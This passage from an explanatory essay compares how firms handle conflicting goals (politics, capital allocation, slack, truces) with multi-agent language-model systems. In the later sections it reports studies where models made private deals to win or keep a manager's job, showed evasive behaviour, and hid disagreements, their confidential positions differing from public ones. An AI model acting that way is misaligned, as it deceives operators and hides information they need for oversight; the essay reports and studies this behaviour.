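The researchers then made one market grow steadily for 200 periods, until it accounted for more than 90 per cent of the total. The political firm now did better when goal conflict was low or moderate, and the collective-interest firm did better when conflict was high.

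A simplified example shows why. Suppose the other two markets each have a size of 1, and a division's contribution is its performance score multiplied by the size of its market. The growing division wants a new strategy, and the other two want to keep the old one:

| Goal conflict | Growing division's score, before and after the change | Score of each other division, before and after | Market size needed for headquarters to change | Market size needed for politics to force a change |
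|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.60 and 0.65 | 0.70 and 0.60 | More than 4 | More than 2.3 |
| Severe | 0.20 and 0.90 | 0.90 and 0.20 | More than 2 | More than 9 |

In the mild case, the growing division gains only 0.05 per unit of market from the new strategy, because it has already adapted to the old one. Headquarters compares this gain with the other divisions' combined loss of 0.20 and waits until the growing division's market is four times its original size. Under politics, the timing doesn't depend on the size of the gains and losses. The strategy changes as soon as the growing division contributes more than the other two together, which happens when its market is about 2.3 times its original size. The earlier change is better for the firm if the growing division can then rework its policies to suit the new strategy and improve well beyond 0.65. Headquarters misses that later improvement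 because it judges each change by the divisions' current policies.

In the severe case, the old strategy keeps the growing division's score low, which limits the division's influence. Headquarters can see the large gain from changing strategy, but the two favoured divisions can block the change until the market is nine times its original size.

The simulation showed a similar pattern. When conflict was low to moderate, the collective-interest firm changed its strategy only after divisions with more than 75 per cent of the market opposed it, compared with 60 to 65 per cent for the political firm. The best time to change was at 50 per cent, so the political firm was also late. When Levinthal and Pham removed the divisions' ability to adapt their own policies, the political firm did worse at every level of conflict. Giving each division an equal vote didn't reproduce the benefit either, and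 it did much worse than the other two methods in the changing market.

Politics helped because it disrupted a strategy that everyone had adjusted to. The result also depends on influence following performance fairly closely. But in a real firm, a division may keep its influence for years after its market has declined, through friendships, committee seats or control of information.

### How headquarters divides the capital

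A firm with several divisions runs what economists call an internal capital market. Headquarters collects the cash the divisions earn, adds any money it raises outside the firm, and decides how much each division can invest. Since headquarters can see all the divisions and isn't tied to any one of them, it should be able to move money to the best projects.

Economists have proposed several reasons why headquarters might still give weak divisions too much, including lobbying. Divisions supply much of the information that headquarters uses, and Gibbons quotes Cyert and March as expecting them to bias it to influence the decision. Headquarters will then adjust for the bias. If it expects every request to be 20 per cent too high, a division that needs $100 million has to ask for $120 million, because an honest request for $100 million would get it only about $83 million. Efforts to change a superior's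 beliefs, which economists call influence activity, take up time even when they change nothing.

Scharfstein and Stein, in *The Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets* (2000), modelled why lobbying might particularly favour weak divisions. Managers who spend time building bargaining power do less productive work. Less output is lost in a weak division, so its manager has more reason to lobby. The chief executive has to offer something in return for the manager's cooperation. This may be a larger capital budget rather than cash, because shareholders watch cash spending and the chief executive would rather keep control of it. Shareholders bear most of the cost of the poor investment. Scharfstein and Stein describe the result as a kind of socialism, in which strong divisions subsidise weak ones.

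Rajan, Servaes and Zingales offered a different explanation in *The Cost of Diversity* (2000). In their model, headquarters has limited power and can't promise in advance how the divisions will share the returns from their investments. A strong division may therefore choose a less productive project whose returns it can keep over a better one whose returns it would have to share. Headquarters moves capital to the weaker division, which looks wasteful, partly to make the two more alike and so more willing to cooperate.

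The model predicts more misallocation when divisions differ more in their resources and opportunities. Rajan and colleagues tested this on diversified US firms from 1980 to 1993. Firms whose divisions differed more tended to invest more in divisions with poor opportunities and to have a lower stock-market value.

Headquarters may also drift towards equal shares without any politics. In *Corporate Capital Allocation*, Bardolet, Fox and Lovallo (2011) argue that managers start from an even split across divisions and adjust too little for differences in opportunity. A business's share of capital then depends partly on how many divisions it is organised into. In a firm with an electronics division and a furniture division, an even split gives electronics half of the capital. If the firm reorganises electronics into consumer and industrial divisions, an even split gives them two thirds between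 them, although the businesses themselves haven't changed.

Bardolet and colleagues found a tendency towards equal shares, first in company accounts and then in experiments with experienced managers. The managers in the experiments had nobody lobbying them and no division of their own to protect, so politics can't be the whole explanation. Better incentives might reduce lobbying, but they wouldn't stop a manager from using the organisation chart as a starting point. Asking for the allocation twice, with the divisions grouped differently each time, would check for this more directly.

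### What outsiders can and can't measure

To show that a firm misallocated capital, a researcher has to know which division had the better opportunities. Divisions have no share price of their own, so researchers often estimate their opportunities from the ratio of market value to asset value at specialised firms in the same industry. This estimate can be inaccurate, because a conglomerate's furniture division may have quite different prospects from the average furniture company.

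This problem can overturn the result. In *Is It Inefficient Investment That Causes the Diversification Discount?* (2001), Whited corrected statistically for errors in the measure of opportunity and found no evidence of inefficient allocation. In *What Do We Know About Cross-Subsidization?* (2004), Chevalier studied pairs of companies that later merged. Some of the investment patterns other researchers had attributed to subsidies between divisions were already present before the mergers, when no headquarters could have moved money between the two businesses.

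The segment accounts may also be misleading, because firms decide how to group their activities into reported segments. Villalonga's *Diversification Discount or Premium?* (2004) used more detailed data on business establishments and found that diversified firms were worth more than comparable specialised ones. This evidence makes the case for widespread misallocation weaker than the early results suggested, though it does not prove that headquarters allocates capital well.

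Records from inside a firm avoid some of these problems. Glaser, Lopez-de-Silanes and Sautner (2013), in *Opening the Black Box*, obtained the planned and actual capital allocations of one multinational conglomerate and surveyed the heads of its business units. When the firm received unexpected cash, unit heads with more power and better connections received larger allocations and increased investment by much more than their colleagues. Their units then performed worse and were less productive, which suggests that the extra money hadn't simply gone to the best opportunities.

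The study covers a single firm, so it can't show how common the pattern is. It does complicate the idea that slack reduces conflict, because the windfall was a form of slack and the more powerful managers captured a large part of it. The other managers may still have accepted the outcome, since nobody necessarily had to lose an existing budget, but a lack of conflict after a windfall would be weak evidence that the money was well spent.

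Surveys give a broader but less exact view. *Capital Allocation and Delegation of Decision-Making Authority Within Firms* (Graham, Harvey and Puri, 2015) surveyed more than 1,000 chief executives and finance chiefs. Most firms said they ranked projects by expected financial value, but the divisional manager's reputation and senior managers' gut feeling also mattered. Executives may well understate the role of politics in their own decisions, yet some firms in Europe and Asia still reported that politics and a preference for balanced allocations affected where their capital went.

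A subunit's power can also reflect its usefulness to the organisation. Levinthal and Pham cite a 1974 study of a university by Pfeffer and Salancik, in which the share of outside grants that a department brought in was the best predictor of its power. Powerful departments obtained larger shares of the internal budget. This way of dividing the budget may reward departments that support the university, but it can leave little for a subject that matters to students but attracts few grants.

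Firms can limit lobbying by making it less effective. Gibbons describes a model by Powell (2015) in which concentrating control gives everyone a stronger reason to influence whoever holds it. It can then be worthwhile to restrict the information that reaches that person, or their freedom to act on it. For example, if headquarters refuses to reopen the annual budget during the year, the firm will miss some good opportunities, but managers will have less reason to spend time lobbying for more money.

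### When a truce hides a problem

Departments that reopened every settlement would have little time for other work. A truce is useful when little is at stake in each decision and conditions are similar to those when the parties agreed to it, as with the routine price changes that Zbaracki and Bergen observed. It does more harm when nobody keeps track of the problems it causes.

Slack makes that cost easy to miss. The rent on the manufacturer's second warehouse appears in the accounts as storage, not as the cost of a dispute between sales and finance. If the rent rises every year, the truce is becoming more expensive, even though the departments seem to get along as well as ever. Padded budget requests can also seem harmless once everyone is used to them, but over time headquarters loses the ability to tell which division really needs the money.

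Asking subunits whether they are satisfied with a policy won't always reveal whether another would serve them better. In Levinthal and Pham's political firm, all three divisions ended up supporting the same core policy nearly 80 per cent of the time in the stable market, and each would have chosen it if asked alone. But a division could support the policy simply because it had spent so long adapting to it, even if it would have done better with another policy and different practices. Removing the politics didn't solve this, since the collective-interest firm also settled on the best core policy less than 70 per cent of the time. It would be more revealing to ask a division which policy it would choose if it could rebuild its own practices as well.

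A firm can also decide in advance when to reopen a settlement. It might review its strategy whenever one division's market share passes a set level, or bring marketing and sales together before a large price change. It could also review safety when near misses rise, rather than waiting for an accident.

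## How far does the comparison with organisations hold?

A manufacturer that rents a second warehouse and an operator that holds back a tenth of its token budget both make a dispute less urgent. If they do so for different reasons, what managers know about slack, or spare resources, may not apply to the token reserve. This table compares six procedures firms use to live with conflicting goals to their closest counterparts among agents.

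| In a firm | Among agents | How alike are they? |
|---|---|---|
| Local rationality, where each department solves its own problem | Narrow subtasks | Largely the same mechanism |
| Plans that meet every department's minimum | Thresholds for each performance measure | Nearly the same rule |
| Attention to goals in turn | Schedulers and switching between modules | Similar outcome, different mechanism |
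| Slack | Token reserves and treasuries | Same effect on scarcity, different origin |
| Equal shares in capital budgets | Equal splits between language models | Similar outcome, probably a different mechanism |
| Routines that work as truces | Repeating the last allocation | Similar outcome, mechanism uncertain |

Like a department head who can't attend to the whole firm, an agent can't take account of a constraint nobody gave it. Dai and colleagues describe the advice in CEO-Bench as "locally rational but globally incompatible", although the benchmark's designers built the conflict in. The problem is easier to fix for agents, because an operator can copy a limit on misinformation into every subtask, whereas a sales manager who knows the stock limit may still have a bonus that depends on exceeding it.

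The comparison also holds closely for thresholds. QACM, the Open RAN method, searches for a power setting at which every measure meets its minimum, much as a planner in a firm looks for a stock level that sales, finance and production can all accept. One difference is that the planner may stop at the first acceptable plan, while QACM compares the predicted results of the possible settings.

Firms switch between goals to avoid deciding how much of one to give up for another. In Arbi-Q, the programmer had already set this trade-off by writing the arbiter's reward, and the arbiter switched between modules to apply it. An operator can read the trade-off and change it.

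Slack in an organisation and token reserves in a multi-agent system both reduce conflict because limits are reached less often. But slack builds up when business is good, and powerful managers can capture it, as the heads of favoured units did in the conglomerate that Glaser and colleagues studied. Someone sets a token reserve by choosing a percentage, and an agent can capture it only if the system lets agents ask for more. An operator, unlike a company's headquarters, can therefore rule out that kind of lobbying.

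Language models in the purchasing game sometimes split resources equally, as managers tend to do with capital. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 15.9 per cent of rounds and GPT-5 Mini in 10.7 per cent. But when Yao and colleagues showed both agents each other's projects, most of the wasteful equal splits disappeared. This suggests that the agents split equally because they lacked information, whereas managers seem to do so even when they have it. The evidence on agents comes from one pair of models, so the contrast is tentative.

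Pairs in the purchasing game that kept their memories repeated a disappointing allocation unchanged 40.7 per cent of the time. Pairs in which one agent lost its memory after every round did so 15.9 per cent of the time. A simpler explanation is that the agents copied last round's figures because they could still see them, though they may instead have been avoiding an argument, as departments do when they keep to a routine.

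### Is concealment more likely than in a firm?

Concealment should be easier to detect among agents than among managers, but there is little reason to think that it happens less often.

A finance manager may praise the chief executive's plan to protect a promotion. Liu (2026), in *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI*, goes too far in arguing that agents don't defend status or form informal coalitions, which would remove a common motive for concealment. When Seyedin and colleagues attached a salary to the manager's job, most of their models made private deals to win or keep the job. *MiniCorp* (2026), which had agents run a simulated firm for 26 weeks, reports evasive behaviour that nobody had specified in the agents' roles.

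Agents can also hide disagreements without having careers to protect. In the promotion and research-manuscript discussions, a sentence giving agents a reason to avoid open conflict was enough to make their public and confidential positions differ far more often. The operator can delete that sentence or add one that asks for honesty. A chief executive can also ask for honesty, but employees may still hide disagreements because the chief executive decides who gets promoted.

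Disagreement is more likely to be concealed among AI agents than among employees because an agent's memory is limited. An employee who lost an argument remembers it and can object if the minutes wrongly record that everyone agreed. An agent has only the context that the system passes to it, so its objection may be lost when another agent summarises the discussion. The record then shows a false agreement, even though no agent misstated its view. Liu calls the burden of keeping information usable as it moves between agents "contextual transaction cost", which includes tokens, delay, loss of detail in summaries, gradual changes of meaning, and the work of checking. An operator can avoid part of the problem by storing each objection in its original words.

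Agents copied from one model are more likely to agree sincerely on a mistake, which no private question will expose if every copy gives the same wrong answer alone. If any two of *n* equally reliable estimates have a correlation of *ρ*, averaging them is only as good as averaging

*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.8, five copies are worth about 1.2 independent opinions. Departments can share mistakes as well, but their staff at least have different training and deal with different people.

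Copies can also cause trouble when their information is correct. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had agents submit jobs to two simulated servers. Server A had just recovered from a failure and could complete six jobs per round, while server B could complete two. In one test, nine agents each had one job and one round left, and all saw the same record of a successful job at A.

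Seven requests to A and two to B would have completed eight jobs. But in all 24 runs in which Claude Haiku 5.5 agents also knew that A could recover and stay available, all nine agents chose A. In each run, A completed six jobs, B received no requests, and three jobs missed their deadline. If each agent had instead chosen at random, with a three-in-four chance of picking A, they would have completed about 7.4 jobs on average. Choosing B was also in each agent's own interest, because with the other eight at A, it had a two-thirds chance of a place at A and was certain of one at B.

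Slack relieves scarcity, but here jobs failed while a quarter of the capacity went unused, so an operator who took B's spare capacity for slack would be mistaken. When the agents in a group received different numbers instead of the same number, with no instruction on how to use them, their requests spread out and more jobs finished. This happened with both GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

### Private questions and repeated disputes

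An employee who fills in a confidential survey has to trust that nobody will trace the answers, whereas an operator can question an agent privately in a separate call and use software to keep its answer from the other agents.

In *Artificial Organisations*, Waites (2026) makes a similar argument about separating roles. A human reviewer can break a rule against looking up an anonymous author, but an agent with no access to a file can't read it, whatever its instructions. In his document-writing system, one agent drafts, another checks the draft against the sources, and a third judges the argument without seeing the sources. The checking agent classified 52 per cent of drafts as fabricated. These observations come from a working system built on one model family, with no comparison group, so they don't show how much the separation contributed. The system also drafted the paper, under Waites's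 direction.

An operator can also rerun a dispute with one thing changed. Ezaki and colleagues started two runs of the nine agents from the same point and showed the record of A's success in only one. The record raised the share choosing A by 69 percentage points for GPT-6 Luna and by 75 for Haiku. A firm can't rerun a budget meeting with one memo removed, so researchers who study real truces or budgets usually can't say for certain what caused the result.

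However, if an operator deletes an objection and repeats the run only once, a change in the allocation may be due to chance. Chen, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Toward an Organizational Science of Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, compared teams that differed only in a label that the program never read. On ten mathematics problems, the scores of these identical teams differed by as much as 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1 in a typical run.

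These advantages help only if the operator uses them. An AI team whose operator reads only the final report could conceal as much as a badly run firm, and do so faster.

### Three direct comparisons

Liu calls agent groups "partial" analogues of organisations. Like departments, they divide work, depend on one another's results and follow recurring routines. But they rely on prompts, stored data, tools and permissions to maintain these patterns, whereas firms rely on trust, employment and professional identity. He concludes that copying an organisation chart can introduce the drawbacks of a hierarchy without the social ties that make it work.

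To test this, Liu simulated 8,000 tasks under seven arrangements and scored each by

quality × probability of success / (1 + *λ* × cost),

where *λ* sets how heavily cost counts. The arrangements designed for agents were almost five times as efficient as those that imitate a human hierarchy, committee or production line. This is weak evidence, because Liu wrote the costs of coordination and the gains from checking into the simulation. His trials with real language models gave a different picture:

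| Arrangement | Commercial models: quality | Commercial models: efficiency | Open models: quality | Open models: efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 92.0 | 81.4 | 68.6 | 41.0 |
| Production line | 89.0 | 39.9 | 76.2 | 29.1 |
| Shared memory | 94.1 | 45.1 | 72.5 | 26.4 |
| Arrangement chosen to suit the task | 92.6 | 53.6 | 75.9 | 32.4 |

A single agent was the most efficient in both groups, partly because the score penalises coordination, and one agent has none. With the open models, the production line had the highest quality, although it is one of the human forms that did badly in the simulation. Each figure rests on only 12 runs with commercial models or 8 with open models, and the trials didn't include a hierarchy or a committee. The trials support Liu's general point that the best arrangement depends on the task and the model, but they don't establish that human forms are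 worse.

In *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles*, Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic about borrowing from firms, provided that engineers adapt what they borrow. They count an organisational principle as constructive only if it improves a chosen measure of performance over a baseline across a set of tasks. One of their examples is debate between agents, which they compare with conflict inside a work group. A moderate amount can bring out different views, but too much can lower performance. Another example is monitoring, which takes more resources as firms and agent systems grow, though larger firms also have more slack for adapting to change.

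The paper by Xian and colleagues offers arguments and examples but no experiment, and it omits much of what matters for conflicting goals. Its comparison of firms with agent systems lists a firm's goals as "determined by management", which leaves out the bargaining that Cyert and March described. According to a review quoted by Csaszar and Eklund, research after Cyert and March also largely overlooked conflict in decision-making. Engineers who borrow from organisation theory will therefore find more on dividing work than on settling disputes over it.

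Chen and colleagues propose varying one part of a system at a time instead of comparing whole systems. Their software separates three choices that most agent frameworks bundle: who is on the team and which member is accountable, how the members coordinate, and which algorithm combines their work. They then moved the label "accountable" from a team's chair to its critic, which ran on a different model.

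Moving the label barely changed the average scores under voting and debate, because neither algorithm uses it. Under an algorithm that has the accountable agent write the final answer, moving the label raised the average score from 0.34 to 0.42 on questions that need facts from several documents, and the gain appeared in all three repeats. With other models, the better choice of accountable agent changed.

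An accountable manager in a firm may work more carefully because a failure would have consequences. In the experiment, the label mattered only when it changed which model wrote the answer. Calling an agent "responsible" does not create the consequences a manager faces, so it gives a designer no reason to expect more care. The experiment used only ten questions per test, and none of the algorithms beat the best single model working alone, so the explanation of when the label has an effect matters more than the numbers.

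None of the three papers tested agents with opposing sub-objectives. Their evidence is about how well groups do shared work, so it applies to conflicts between goals only by analogy.

### Does organisation theory transfer or mislead?

The argument for applying lessons from organisations to agent systems is that people and agents share certain limits. Herbert Simon argued that people with limited time, information and attention look for solutions that are good enough. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) applies this to agents and proposes judging an agent's decision by what the agent could have known and done with its resources. Waites compares a model's limited context window with a manager's limited attention. If these limits explain why firms divide work and rely on rules, agent systems should run into the same problems and benefit from similar solutions.

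The argument against the comparison is that organisation theory assumes things about people that aren't true of language models. In *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams*, Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand (2026) tested one such assumption, that workers respond to authority by reconsidering their views. Five agents wrote market reports on 43 laptops, once as a flat team and once with a manager that could send work back up to twice. The roles, models and data were the same both times. Organisation theory predicted clearer writing under the manager, while research on language models predicted vaguer writing.

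The flat teams' reports scored about 0.09 points higher for both clarity and usefulness on a five-point scale, and the managed teams used 50 per cent more tokens. The managed teams' reports also contained 53 per cent more hedging words, such as "may" and "could". Their first drafts were no vaguer than the flat teams' reports, so the extra hedging appeared during revision. A typical revised draft kept 88 per cent of the previous one, with softer claims and added qualifications. The writers complied without changing much of their analysis, even though they faced no penalty for ignoring the manager.

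The difference in quality is small and comes from scores given by language models. Two people who compared 20 pairs of reports disagreed and showed no clear preference. The increase in hedging is firmer evidence because it was measured by simply counting words, although some of the added caution may have been justified.

Other experiments on hierarchy have produced conflicting results. Agachan and colleagues report that *OrgAgent* (2026) found hierarchies better on reading comprehension and multi-step questions, while *Can Lessons From Human Teams Be Applied to Multi-Agent Systems?* (2025) found flat teams better on common-sense and social reasoning. They suggest that authority helps when a manager can check an answer and does harm when the manager can only give an opinion. Many managers of people would recognise that rule, so the finding isn't wholly evidence against applying lessons from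 human organisations to AI systems.

The two views make different predictions about experiments that researchers could run now:

| Experiment | If organisation theory transfers | If it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Let a worker agent's future budget depend on its manager's approval | The agent hides more disagreement as the stake grows | The wording of the instructions matters, and the stake makes little difference |
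| Have two agents settle many small allocations, then a large one | They reopen the dispute when the stakes rise | They repeat the usual split |
| Divide one of two agents into two, with the same projects and full information | The projects' combined share rises from a half towards two thirds | The share stays about the same |
| Keep the team's structure and change the model | The same structure keeps doing best | The best structure changes |

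The last row has some evidence against transfer, from Chen and colleagues' accountable agents. The evidence for the first row is mixed. Agents in the public-goods game contributed far more once a manager could punish them, so penalties can change what agents do. But the report writers complied without any penalty, so having a stake may have little effect on what agents say.

Agachan and colleagues propose adding a penalty or a lasting stake to their experiment, and comparing revisions that a manager requests with revisions that a failed factual check triggers. If the hedging appears only with the manager, authority is the likely cause. If it appears with both, the writers may soften their claims whenever they have to revise, and the comparison with a boss and a subordinate would explain very little.
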